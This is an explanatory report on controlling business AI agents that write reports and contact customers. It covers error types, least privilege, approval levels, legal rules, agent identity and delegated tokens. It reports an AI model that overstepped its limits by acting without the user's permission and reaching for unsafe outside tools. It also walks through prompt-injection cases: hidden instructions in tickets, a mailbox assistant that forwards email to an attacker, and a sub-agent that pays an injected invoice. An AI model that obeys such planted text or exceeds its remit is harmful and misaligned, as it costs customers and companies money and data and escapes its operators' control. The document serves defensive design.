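# Permissions, approval steps and supervision for AI agents that write reports and contact customers

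## What business agents do and how they go wrong

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses steps and carries them out with tools, such as reading a database or sending an email. Companies now use agents to prepare financial and management reports, answer customers and update records. An agent's remit is what the company has assigned it to do and what it must leave alone. Most of the methods for keeping an agent within its remit are older than language models and come from computer security and bookkeeping. They include narrow access, written rules, approval by a second person and records that let someone trace a mistake.

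A language model produces only text, so it affects other systems through tool calls. A tool call is a single request from the agent to another system, with parameters such as the recipient, the amount or the record. The developer first gives the model a list of tools, with a short description and the parameters of each. To refund a customer, the model writes a line such as `issue_refund(customer=20918, order=7731, amount=45.00)`. Ordinary software reads that line, passes the request to the payment system and returns the result to the model as text. The model then writes the next request, or a closing message if the job is done. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in a list of security risks maintained by the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), describes the same loop, in which an agent calls a model repeatedly and the output of earlier calls directs the later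 ones.

The model only writes the request for a tool call and other software executes it, so a company can put controls between the two. The controls that decide whether a tool call can go ahead form the permission layer. They matter most for write actions, the tool calls that change something or contact someone. Reading a table also carries risks, but a bad read does no harm until the agent uses the result.

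An assistant that drafts replies to customers and an agent that sends them may run on the same model and produce the same words. An employee reads the assistant's draft and can correct a mistake, such as a wrong amount, before sending it. Fixing a poor draft takes the employee about a minute. An agent's reply goes out as soon as the model writes the tool call, unless someone has built in a check, so the customer may read a mistake and act on it. The agent can also repeat that mistake across a few hundred tickets before anyone looks.

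### What companies delegate

OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (April 2026), which announced agents that a whole team can share, gives typical examples of what business agents do. The Weekly Metrics Reporter pulls data every Friday, creates charts, writes a summary and shares the report with the team. The Lead Outreach Agent researches potential customers who have contacted the company, scores them against the company's criteria, drafts personal follow-up emails and updates the customer database. OpenAI's accountants built a third agent for the month-end close, when a company settles its books for the month. It prepares journal entries (the individual bookings), reconciles balance sheet accounts with the records behind them and analyses variances (the gaps between actual and expected figures). Its workpapers contain the inputs and control totals that a reviewer needs.

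The outreach agent is easy to misjudge because it both drafts emails and updates customer records. OpenAI's own sales team uses an agent of this kind, and its drafts go to the salesperson's inbox, where a person decides whether to send them. Updating the customer database, however, is a write action, and a manager who thinks of the agent only as a drafting assistant may never ask who checks the records.

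These agents can work unattended, either on a schedule or when they receive requests in the messaging service Slack, and they remember earlier corrections. The person who builds an agent can require it to ask before sensitive steps such as sending an email. OpenAI reports that the month-end agent finishes its work in minutes, and a manager at the software company Rippling credits a sales agent with work that used to take each salesperson five to six hours a week. OpenAI is describing its own product and gives no error rates, so these reports are good evidence of which tasks companies delegate but not of how well the agents do them.

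Two hypothetical agents can represent most of this work. The reporting agent reads sales and finance tables each Friday and posts a summary to a shared channel, which is its only write action. The customer agent reads support tickets and drafts replies. Its two write actions, sending those replies and issuing refunds, both take effect outside the company.

### Four kinds of error

An agent makes a scope error when it takes a kind of action it is not allowed to take. It makes a target error when the kind of action is allowed but the recipient, record or amount is wrong. It makes a content error when the action and recipient are right but what the report or message says is wrong. A disclosure error occurs when information reaches someone who is not entitled to it.

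| Kind of error | Reporting agent | Customer agent |
|---|---|---|
| Scope error | Finds a wrong entry in the finance tables and corrects it, although its job is only to read them | Changes the delivery address on an order, although its job covers only replies and refunds |
| Target error | Posts the summary to the marketing channel instead of the management channel; members of both may see the figures | Refunds 450 euros instead of 45, or refunds another customer with the same surname |
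| Content error | Counts one region's sales twice and reports growth of 8 percent where the tables show 5 | Tells a customer that she has 60 days to return a product when the policy allows 30 |
| Disclosure error | Includes individual salaries in a summary that the whole company can read | Copies another customer's address and order history into a reply |

One tool call can contain several of these errors. If the customer agent sends an account statement to the wrong customer, it makes a target error and also a disclosure error, because a stranger now has someone's account details.

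The division is useful mainly because each kind of error shows up in a different place. A scope error often shows in the name of the tool, since the reporting agent should not call any tool that edits a table. In a target error, the agent calls the right tool with the wrong parameters, so a check has to compare the refund with the ticket and the order. Content errors appear in free text, where a reader who does not check the sales tables will find growth of 8 percent as plausible as growth of 5 percent. Whether a disclosure is an error depends as much on who reads the text as on what it says, so salary figures that are appropriate in a message to the finance director would be a breach in the company-wide channel.

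### Where the errors come from

All four can happen without anyone intending harm. The instructions may be vague, or the model may invent a figure, which researchers call hallucination. An outsider can also cause them deliberately through prompt injection, which is input that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. Prompt injection works because the company's instructions, the customer's ticket and the contents of a database all reach the model as one sequence of text, and the model cannot reliably distinguish the instructions it should follow from the text it should only read.

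The customer agent reads text from strangers all day, so it is badly exposed to instructions hidden in that text. Suppose a complaint about a late parcel ends with a note to the agent that appears to come from the support manager. An agent that follows the note might change an address on the account (a scope error), apply the refund to someone else's order (a target error), promise a discount that does not exist, or include another customer's details in the reply. The reporting agent is safer because it reads the company's own tables, but sales tables have fields for notes and company names, which customers sometimes fill in through a web form.

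It is hard to say how common such attacks are. The 2026 edition of OWASP's list puts prompt injection first, as practitioners have done for three years running. Yet Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that a ranking by recorded incidents alone would leave it out of the top ten. OWASP attributes this to security teams fighting injection hard, so that few clean cases reach a public database. That may well be right, but the count would also be low if attackers seldom tried. Either way, OWASP recommends that developers assume an attacker will eventually get past the model's instructions, and that they limit in advance what the model can do and where its output can go. OpenAI states that workspace agents have built-in safeguards against misleading outside content, but its announcement gives no figures on how often the safeguards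 work.

Two other entries on the OWASP list closely match types of error in the table. Sensitive information disclosure is second, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that practitioners' views of it agree closely with the incident record. Misinformation, which covers wrong or unsupported output credible enough to influence a decision, rose from ninth to seventh and is among the most frequent by incident count. The list covers all applications of language models, including chatbots, so these ranks don't measure how often reporting or customer agents fail.

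Agents also exceed their authority when no attacker is involved. In late September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had scrapped the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model release over safety concerns*. The model went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

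The case is fairly relevant to office work because OpenAI had meant the model for ChatGPT and Codex, and OpenAI's workspace agents run on Codex. The press reports give no rates, so we can't tell from them how often a customer agent built on such a model would exceed its remit. The problem may be hard to fix because of a trade-off that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, describes in Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. The trade-off is between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", by which she means giving up when a task runs into difficulty. For example, when a table fails to load, a company wants its reporting agent to look for another way to get the data, but not to use a colleague's login.

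### Least privilege and the second signature

If there is no guarantee that the model will stay within its remit, the system around it has to limit the damage. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out the principles for doing this on computers shared by many users. The best known is least privilege, which means that every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. The reporting agent, for example, should have permission only to read certain tables and post in one channel. Another principle, complete mediation, requires a check of authority on every access to every object, so a permission layer that checked only the first tool call of a run would violate it.

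Least privilege determines how much access to give. Role-based access control, which a US standard has described since 2004, is a common way to administer it. Administrators attach permissions to a role, such as support clerk or payroll officer, and then assign people or programs to the role. When someone changes jobs, the administrator assigns them a different role instead of editing individual permissions. Roles limit the kinds of operations and data available, so they work well against scope errors. But an agent in a support role that allows refunds can still issue the wrong refund, and neither the role nor least privilege in its usual form will catch the error.

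Accountants have long guarded against that sort of mistake with separation of duties, which requires more than one person to take part in a task that lends itself to fraud or costly error. The standard example is a cheque that needs two signatures. In its full form, separation of duties keeps four functions apart: authorizing a transaction, holding the asset, recording the transaction and reconciling the records. Banks apply the idea to single transactions through a process called maker-checker, in which one employee, the maker, enters a payment and another, the checker, must confirm it before the money moves. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a similar principle in computing, which they call separation of privilege, and explain that a lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one.

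Under maker-checker, the customer agent prepares a refund and an employee checks it. The employee can catch the 450-euro refund that should have been 45 if they look at the order. The month-end agent is a harder case because it prepares both the journal entries and the reconciliations, which an auditor would prefer to have done by different people. If the model misunderstands how to book a certain kind of invoice, it may make the same mistake in the reconciliation, and the two will agree. The human reviewer then has to make the independent check that separate clerks used to provide.

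OWASP applies these older principles to language models. It uses the term "excessive agency" for a weakness that lets a system take damaging actions when the model's output is unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated, regardless of why the model went wrong. OWASP traces this weakness to three causes.

Excessive functionality means that the agent has tools, or functions within tools, that it doesn't need for its job. For example, a developer who wants the agent to read documents may pick a ready-made extension that can also modify and delete them, or may leave a tool from an early trial connected after the team has switched to a better one. Excessive permissions mean that the account a tool uses has more access than the tool needs. A tool meant only for reading may log in to the database with an identity that can also insert, update and delete data, or it may use one powerful account that can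 open every user's files. Both problems breach the principle of least privilege. Excessive autonomy means that the agent carries out high-impact actions without independent confirmation, such as deleting a user's documents without asking, even though its tools and access may be appropriate.

Practitioners have become more worried about excessive agency, which rose from sixth place to third in the 2026 list. OWASP (2026) compared the experts' ranking for that list with thousands of real incidents. In the same announcement, Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, says this is the risk where the experts' judgment most clearly matches the incident record. Zenity backs the project and has a commercial interest in the subject, so the change in rank is better evidence than his comment.

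The OWASP entry describes a mailbox assistant in which the causes combine. The assistant only needs to read incoming email to summarize it for the user, but the developer chooses an extension that can also send email. An attacker emails the user hidden instructions, and the assistant follows them, searching the inbox for sensitive information and forwarding it to the attacker. Any one of three changes would have prevented this: a read-only extension, a login with read-only access, or a rule that the user must review and send every draft. A cap on emails per hour would only have reduced the loss.

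Like the mailbox assistant, the reporting agent poses far fewer risks once it has only the access its job requires, because most of what could go wrong no longer can. Restricting access helps less with the customer agent, which needs permission to send replies and pay refunds to do its job. The company can narrow both functions, but after that it can reduce the risk further only by giving the agent less autonomy, and each reduction takes up some of an employee's time.

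## Deciding what an agent may do alone

Someone at the company has to turn the agent's job description into a list of actions and decide how much freedom the agent gets for each one. A description such as "answers customers' questions and refunds them where the policy allows" gives a new employee a rough idea of the limits, but it is of little use to the permission layer, which handles only tool calls.

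### From a job description to a list of actions

The list should start from the agent's tools, because a job description leaves out actions nobody thought of. For example, the link to a support system may let the agent merge two customer accounts, even if its job never requires this. The manager writes down every tool call the agent could make, marks those the job needs and forbids the rest, which removes what OWASP calls excessive functionality.

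One tool often covers actions that deserve different treatment. The same tool issues refunds of 20 euros and 2,000 euros, so each line of the list should name a tool and a range of parameters, such as refunds of up to 50 euros. The manager then asks four questions about each line.

An action counts as reversible if the company can restore the earlier state before anyone has relied on the change. A wrong entry in the customer database is reversible if the system keeps the old value and nobody has used the new one. An email to a customer is not reversible. A post in an internal channel falls in between, since someone can delete it but colleagues may already have read it.

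What an agent may do alone depends partly on who will see the result. A customer may act on a wrong figure, while a colleague who spots it can ask about it. The audience also matters when deciding what the agent may read, because anything it reads may turn up in what it writes.

Whether an agent may act alone should depend partly on how much money or legal commitment the action carries. Promises count as well as payments, because a reply that gives a customer 60 days to return a product can cost as much as a refund.

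How often an agent performs a task can be a reason both for and against letting it act alone. Approving 200 replies a day at a minute each takes more than three hours, which favors letting the agent send them without approval. But the more replies it sends, the more times it can repeat a mistake.

The answers place each action at one of four levels. If an action is "forbidden", the permission layer always blocks it, or the agent has no tool for it. At "draft only", the agent writes the text or prepares the entry, and an employee sends or books it from their own account. At "act after approval", the agent writes the complete tool call, and the permission layer holds it until a person approves or rejects it. At "act alone", the call goes through immediately.

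Drafting requires more of the employee than approval does. To send a draft, the employee has to open the text and put their own name to it, and will often rewrite a sentence or two. Approving takes one click, and whether people notice errors before they click is a separate question.

To assign the levels, the manager first forbids any action the job doesn't need. An action can usually go to "act alone" if the company can undo it, it stays inside the company and it involves no money. Everything else starts at "act after approval". It moves to "act alone" only if the company could accept the worst likely mistake being repeated as many times as it could happen in a day. "Draft only" suits the rare messages that someone would rewrite anyway. Test results can later justify moving an action up or down.

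The table applies this to the two example agents, with invented but plausible volumes.

| Action | Can the company undo it? | Who sees the result? | Money or commitment | How often | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reporting agent** | | | | | |
| Read the sales and finance tables | Nothing changes | Nobody until the agent writes | None | Every Friday | Act alone |
| Read individual salaries | Nothing changes | Possibly every reader of the summary | None, but a breach of privacy if they leak | Never needed | Forbidden |
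| Edit a finance table | Yes, if the system keeps old values | Everyone who uses the table | Could distort the accounts | Never needed | Forbidden |
| Post the summary to the management channel | Only until someone reads it | Managers | None directly, but managers act on it | Once a week | Act after approval |
| Write the quarterly letter to the bank | Not once it is sent | The bank | Loan terms may depend on it | Four times a year | Draft only |
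| **Customer agent** | | | | | |
| Read a ticket and that customer's orders | Nothing changes | Nobody until the agent writes | None | 300 times a day | Act alone |
| Send a reply from a fixed list | No | One customer | Very little | 200 a day | Act alone |
| Send a reply in its own words | No | One customer | May contain a promise | 60 a day | Act after approval |
| Answer a customer who threatens to sue | No | The customer and perhaps a lawyer | High | Twice a month | Draft only |
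| Refund up to 50 euros | Rarely | One customer | Up to 50 euros | 40 a day | Act alone |
| Refund more than 50 euros | Rarely | One customer | The price of the order | 5 a day | Act after approval |
| Change a delivery address | Until the parcel leaves | The customer and the courier | The value of the goods | Outside its job | Forbidden |

Customer replies take up two rows because the permission layer can't use a tool's name to distinguish a message that gives a delivery date from one that promises a discount. Two separate tools are safer than relying on the agent to label each message, since a hidden instruction in a ticket might change the label. One tool sends replies from a fixed list, with ordinary software filling in the date and order number, and the other sends free text. The agent may still pick the wrong fixed reply, but it can't use that tool to invent a return policy. If a company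 can't separate a tool's harmless uses from its risky ones in a similar way, the whole tool should get the stricter level.

The 50-euro limit on refunds is a business decision. If the agent issues 40 refunds a day and all of them are wrong, the company loses at most 2,000 euros a day. That might be a serious loss for a shop that sells phone cases, but it would be minor for an airline.

### Standing and temporary permissions

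The four levels define who decides on an action, but not how long the agent keeps the access it needs. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, February 2026) addresses this question. The paper, by three Google DeepMind researchers, presents a conceptual framework and contains no experiments.

The paper starts from an old problem in computer security called the confused deputy, in which an outsider tricks a program into using valid access that the outsider lacks. Prompt injection can trick an agent in the same way, so every permission an agent holds is also a risk for as long as the agent holds it. For routine tasks that matter little and are easy to reverse, the paper accepts this risk and proposes standing permissions, which the agent keeps and uses without asking, because requiring consent each time would slow the work and protect very little.

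In high-stakes areas, such as healthcare or critical infrastructure, they want the system to grant access only when a task needs it, with a person's prior approval where appropriate, and to withdraw it when the task ends. For example, an agent that handles the month-end close could have permanent read access to the ledger but permission to book entries only during the days of the close. An attacker who gained control of the agent mid-month could then do little with it. Temporary access does not prevent the agent from booking a wrong entry during the close.

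Having a person approve every action isn't a solution either. Tomašev and colleagues warn of alarm fatigue, in which people who receive too many requests start accepting them without looking. They would let routine work run smoothly and require more effort from the reviewer, such as a written reason, when the stakes or uncertainty are higher. They also worry about employees who have no real control over the outcome and are there mainly to take the blame.

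The framework fits the customer agent less well. Its standing permissions are for tasks that are both unimportant and reversible, and its temporary ones are for critical work, but most customer replies are unimportant and irreversible. The paper lists sending an external email as an irreversible task that needs stricter control than drafting one. If an employee had to approve all 260 daily replies, this would take over four hours a day and soon lead to alarm fatigue. The paper also proposes delegating a task only if someone can check the outcome precisely, and otherwise breaking it into smaller tasks until this is possible. That proposal is more useful here, and separating the fixed replies from the free ones is a modest version of it.

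### How common irreversible actions are

Few figures exist on how much freedom companies give their agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through its public API. Only 0.8 percent of the actions appeared to be irreversible; Anthropic gives emailing a customer as an example. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 percent of the calls. In 80 percent, the agent appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval requirement.

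Anthropic's own model, Claude, made these classifications. It read each tool call with its context, including the developer's instructions and the earlier conversation, and judged whether the action was reversible and whether a person was involved. Anthropic's researchers checked samples by hand and found that Claude was nearly always right when it judged that no person was involved, but sometimes saw involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper limits. The estimates could also be too low, since a customer's employees may review the work later, outside the data that Anthropic can see.

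The 0.8 percent figure is weak evidence about customer service. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, while customer service, sales and finance each made up no more than a few percent. The sample also gives more weight to agents that make many calls in a row, as coding agents do when they edit one file after another. Suppose the customer agent reads a ticket, looks up the customer, finds the order, checks the policy and sends a reply. Only the reply is irreversible, but that is one call in five, 25 times the share in Anthropic's sample. A manager would most like to know how many of the irreversible actions had a person involved, and the three headline percentages don't include that.

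Anthropic also had Claude score the calls for risk from 1 to 10 and averaged the scores over groups of similar actions. Retrieving and displaying patients' medical records averaged 4.4, higher than the 3.6 for deploying fixes to live web applications, although displaying a record changes nothing. Automatic meeting reminders averaged 1.7. Anthropic presents the scores as rough comparisons, but they are a reason to ask who sees the result as well as whether the company can undo the action.

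Claude detected human involvement in 87 percent of calls on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the steps multiply, and it advises regulators not to require approval of every action. Anthropic sells agents, so it benefits from that advice, and its main evidence comes from programmers, who can run the code to see whether it works. It concedes that people may be slower to give up step-by-step approval where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. Financial reports often take that much expertise to check.

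### Choices the law has already made

Some decisions about an agent's level of autonomy aren't entirely up to the manager. For customer messages, the first question is who is responsible for a wrong reply. In 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that a passenger could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. But the reply linked to a page with the airline's policy, which ruled out claims after the journey.

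Air Canada refused to pay and argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told Moffatt. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia rejected this argument. It held that the company was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot, and that a customer had no reason to check one part of the site against another. The airline had to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions don't bind other courts, but a company would still be unwise to count on a court blaming the software. The table therefore treats a free-text reply as a possible commitment.

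US brokers work under much more specific rules. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry's self-regulatory body, sorts written messages to ordinary investors by audience size. Under FINRA's *2210. Communications with the Public*, a message that reaches more than 25 retail investors within 30 days is a retail communication, which a qualified supervisor, called a principal, must approve before use. Messages to 25 or fewer are correspondence, which the firm must supervise but need not approve one by one. Retail communications that neither recommend an investment nor promote a product also need no prior approval. A broker's AI agent could therefore explain on its own how to reset a password, but a principal must approve a product offer to 500 clients before the agent sends it.

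In July 2026, FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026) proposed to let firms decide which categories of retail communication need approval in advance. In their written procedures, firms would have to consider factors such as the product's complexity, whether the message includes a recommendation or performance data, and how they distribute it. A firm that didn't review everything beforehand would have to train its staff, monitor outgoing messages and keep evidence that it did so. FINRA argues partly that AI produces messages quickly and in large numbers, and that the correct standard depends on how widely a message spreads and what it recommends. The comment period ended on 11 September 2026, but the existing rule applies until FINRA adopts a new version.

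The proposal would keep the existing content standards, which require messages to be fair, balanced and not misleading. FINRA holds firms responsible for their messages whether a person or an AI system wrote them.

FINRA has so far offered observations about agents but no new rules. *GenAI*, the generative AI chapter of its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (December 2025), lists agents that exceed their authority as a risk and suggests that firms consider where to place human oversight and how to restrict what agents can do. Ruppert's *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, which FINRA posted on 27 January 2026 (Orrick, *FINRA publishes agentic AI overview within financial services*, 2026), describes the kinds of agent that firms are trying out, including conversational agents that carry out tasks across several systems, and states that it creates no new requirements. A broker therefore has to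 use the general rules on supervision and communications to decide what an agent may do alone.

For financial reports, the main US law is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which covers companies that report to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Section 404 requires management to assess every year whether the company's internal control over financial reporting works, and at larger companies an outside auditor must also give an opinion. These controls have to provide reasonable assurance that the company records transactions properly and spends money only with management's authorization. The law doesn't require a person to approve each journal entry, but management has to show that its controls work, which is hard when an agent books entries alone and also reconciles them. Booking entries therefore belongs at "act after approval" until the company has an independent check that satisfies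 its auditor. The weekly sales summary falls outside these controls unless its figures feed into the published accounts.

In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone credit would normally qualify, but refusing a refund of 45 euros rarely would. The article allows such decisions if a contract requires them, if a law authorizes them or if the person explicitly consents. If the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand that a human intervene and can contest the result.

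An approval step takes a decision outside Article 22 only if the approver really makes the decision. European data protection authorities said in their 2018 guidelines on automated decision-making that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the outcome, and that a token gesture isn't enough. If an employee approved a credit agent's refusals without reading them, the decisions would still be automated.

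Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies only to high-risk AI systems, such as those that select job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. It requires developers to design these systems so that people can understand their limits, avoid relying on them too much, override their output and stop them. An agent that posts sales figures or answers questions about parcels normally isn't high-risk, so Article 14 doesn't apply to it. The duties don't yet apply to high-risk systems either. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

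Singapore published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI on 22 January 2026 and updated it on 20 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists its four parts as assessing and limiting risks in advance, making people meaningfully accountable, putting technical controls in place and enabling users to act responsibly. Sorting an agent's actions before it starts work is one way to do the first. The framework is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organizations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

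### Many small actions

A list that assigns a level to each action can miss harm that builds up over many actions, even when each one is at the correct level. Suppose a customer asks for a refund of 450 euros and the approver refuses. The customer then makes nine separate complaints, and the agent pays 50 euros for each without asking anyone. Or customers learn that the agent refunds everyone who reports a damaged parcel, and 40 small refunds a day become 300, costing up to 15,000 euros a day.

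Summaries can also reveal private information when combined. If the reporting agent gives each team's monthly salary costs, and one team's total rises from 41,200 to 46,000 euros after a single person joins, any reader can work out that the new employee earns about 4,800 euros a month, even though the agent never read an individual salary and neither summary contains one.

Tomašev and colleagues note that an attacker can break a harmful goal into harmless-looking tasks, so that the harm appears only when someone combines the results. They also recommend writing permissions as code, which lets a company check the joint effect of many separate grants. That check would expose an agent that has gained a new tool every month until it can do far more than anyone intended, but it wouldn't expose the nine refunds, which need only one permission. Anthropic's study can't show how common such patterns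 are, because its researchers judged each call in isolation and couldn't link the calls into longer runs.

The objection applies to a list that covers only single calls, but the list can also include limits on running totals. Under FINRA's rule, for example, a message counts as correspondence until it reaches a 26th investor within 30 days, when it becomes a retail communication. The company can likewise apply its 50-euro limit to the total refunded to a customer over the past 30 days. An employee would then review the second of the nine refunds. A daily limit on total refunds to all customers would reduce the loss from the damaged-parcel rumour. Software can enforce both limits as written rules.

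Totals work for money and messages because software can count them. They don't help when readers can infer someone's salary by combining two summaries, or when each of an agent's replies is a little more generous than the policy and customers come to expect that generosity. To notice either problem, someone has to read several weeks of the agent's output, including the messages it was allowed to send without approval.

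## Giving the agent an account and limiting what it can reach

A list of permitted actions has no effect until the systems the agent uses enforce it. A finance database grants or refuses access based on the account making the request, so the agent's account determines how much it can read and change when it strays from its instructions.

### Whose authority the agent uses

Suppose Maria, a regional sales manager, asks the reporting agent how her region did last month. To answer, the agent has to query the finance database. It can use Maria's connection, a connection that all the agent's users share, or an identity of its own.

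If the agent uses Maria's connection, she signs in the first time she asks and allows the agent to read data on her behalf. The agent then queries the database as Maria, and the database returns only what she could open herself. OpenAI's help page for its shared agents, *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*, calls this option the "end-user account".

This arrangement keeps Maria from using the agent to see tables she isn't allowed to see. It protects less when the finance director asks, because the agent can then reach everything the director can, far more than a sales question needs. The database's log records the name of whoever asked. Unless it also records which application made the request, nobody can tell later whether Maria or the agent opened a table, and she may be held responsible for steps the agent took without her seeing them.

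With a shared connection, the person who builds the agent signs in to the database once, and every later request goes through that account. Maria doesn't sign in, and she gets answers from whatever the account can read, even if she couldn't open the same tables herself. The database's log lists every request under that account, so to find out who asked, the company has to match the log entry with the agent platform's records.

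A builder in a hurry may connect the agent using their own login. OpenAI warns that anyone who can use the agent may then be able to read data or take actions as the builder. An email the agent sends for Maria would go out under the builder's name. The Friday report may also stop when the builder leaves the company and IT closes the account. OpenAI recommends using a service account instead, which belongs to a program rather than a person, and giving it access only to what the agent needs. Administrators can also decide which employees may publish agents with shared connections.

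A company can go further than a service account, which several programs might share, and give the agent its own identity. It registers the agent in its employee directory and grants that entry access to particular systems. The agent then appears under its own name in the database's log, and the company can withdraw its access without locking out a person or another program. The company still has to link the entry to a person who is responsible for the agent.

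Microsoft Entra Agent ID gives each agent its own identity in Entra, Microsoft's directory service. A developer creates a blueprint, a template for one kind of agent, and then makes agents from it. The company names a sponsor, a person who is accountable for the agent's access and how long that access lasts. Administrators can set conditions for an agent's sign-in and block either a single agent or all agents made from one blueprint. An agent can work under its own authority, for example overnight, or on behalf of a signed-in user.

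*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources on how agents get their authority. It recommends that an agent's identity record include its operator, the person or process that authorized it, its tools, the scope of its authority and the period for which it is valid. It also recommends a new approval whenever the tools change. An agent approved to read a calendar can do much more harm once somebody gives it access to email, even if its name and login stay the same.

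A separate identity improves the log and makes the agent easier to shut off, but it doesn't stop Maria from getting figures she isn't allowed to see, because everyone who uses the agent still draws on the same access. The review describes a similar gap in the identity systems of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, where the service that receives a request can identify which agent sent it but not what the person behind the request had delegated. When employees ask questions, it is better for the agent to present the user's authority along with its own identity, so that the database returns only what the user may see and the log records both the agent and the user.

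Public guidance on agent identity and access is at an early stage. In February 2026, the cybersecurity centre of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on identity and authorization for software and AI agents. NIST asked for comments on how companies should identify agents, limit their authority and trace their actions, and on how far existing standards can be used. The paper proposes a project and sets no requirements, so companies can't yet choose an agent platform based on its compliance with a NIST standard for agent identity.

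### Delegated tokens

An agent usually connects to a user's account with a delegated token, a string of characters that the agent's software attaches to each request. Most services issue these tokens under a standard called OAuth. The user signs in with the service that holds the data, and the service then issues the token, so the agent never receives the user's password.

The token gives the agent only part of Maria's authority. Its scopes define which operations the agent can perform, such as reading files (`files.read`) or sending email (`email.send`), and the service rejects the token after it expires. With only `files.read`, the agent can open only files that Maria can open, and it can't delete them even if she can.

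Older software often uses an API key, a fixed secret that works for anyone who holds it. Surapani and colleagues point out that the receiving service can't tell the intended agent from a compromised one that presents the same key, and that a key doesn't tie a request to a task or to the person behind it. Somebody also has to revoke the key by hand. Some tokens are of little use if stolen on their own, because the sender must also prove that it holds a matching cryptographic key. That proof identifies the sender, but an agent that has followed a hidden instruction in a ticket can still supply it.

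Scopes are also coarse. `email.send` covers both a reply to one customer and a message to every customer, and `files.read` doesn't specify which files a task requires. An extension to OAuth, Rich Authorization Requests, lets software ask for authority over a particular transaction, such as one payment of a stated amount. But a person or program still has to turn an instruction like "sort out these tickets" into a correct list of permitted transactions before the service can enforce that list.

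Expiry limits how long a stolen token is useful, but it isn't tied to when the task ends. If the agent finishes Maria's report in four minutes and the token lasts an hour, the agent keeps its access for 56 minutes longer than it needs. Many services also issue a refresh token, which lets the agent's software get new tokens without another sign-in, so access can outlast any single token. A token can also expire too early, halfway through a long job. Asking the user to approve again each time would solve both problems, but Surapani and colleagues expect people to tire of it and choose a broad option to remember their approval.

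An agent may also hand part of its job, such as reading invoices, to a second agent, called a sub-agent. The easiest way to do this is to pass on its whole token, but this creates a risk by giving the sub-agent permissions it doesn't need.

Surapani and colleagues give an example in which a user authorizes an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox. One email contains a hidden request for a payment. The agent passes this request to a finance sub-agent without the restriction that the job is read-only. The sub-agent calls the payment system with a valid credential, and the payment goes through. The payment system has no way to detect that the request came from a stranger's email and not from the user.

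If the agent had instead derived a narrower token for this job that only allowed reading invoices, the payment system would have rejected the call regardless of either model's reasoning. Tokens called macaroons support this because the holder can add restrictions, such as a time limit or a maximum number of uses, before passing the token on. The receiving service has to understand and enforce those restrictions. Surapani and colleagues describe the versions designed for agents as early proposals. Companies that can't use them can get some of the same protection by giving each sub-agent its own account with few permissions.

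### How the limits combine

Several parties can limit the same agent. The source system limits the account, the scopes limit the token, the company's administrator limits the app that links the agent to the system, and the builder limits the individual agent. Since each of them can block a request, the agent reaches only what all of them allow:

reachable = account's permissions ∩ token's scopes ∩ administrator's settings ∩ agent's settings

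The symbol ∩ means the part the sets have in common. Suppose a service account can open and edit the Sales, Finance and HR drives. The token allows only reading, the administrator has blocked the HR drive, and the builder has restricted the agent to a single document on the Sales drive. The agent can read that document and nothing else. If the builder forgets the restriction, the agent can read everything on the Sales and Finance drives.

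OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* treats the source system's approval, the scopes and ChatGPT's action settings as separate checks. Approving a scope in Microsoft's directory doesn't turn on the matching action in ChatGPT, and changing ChatGPT's policy for new actions doesn't withdraw the consent the company has given to Microsoft. To remove access permanently, an administrator has to check the settings in both Microsoft's directory and ChatGPT.

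The settings also differ in how precisely they can limit access. For Google Drive, an administrator can allow or block whole shared drives but can't exclude a single folder or file. If the finance team keeps its sales tables and payroll on the same drive, the administrator has to allow both or neither, and the simplest fix is to move payroll to another drive. For SharePoint, Microsoft's system for shared documents, the administrator can also exclude files with selected sensitivity labels, if employees have labelled them. The equivalent setting for Outlook excludes labelled emails but doesn't separately check the labels on attachments.

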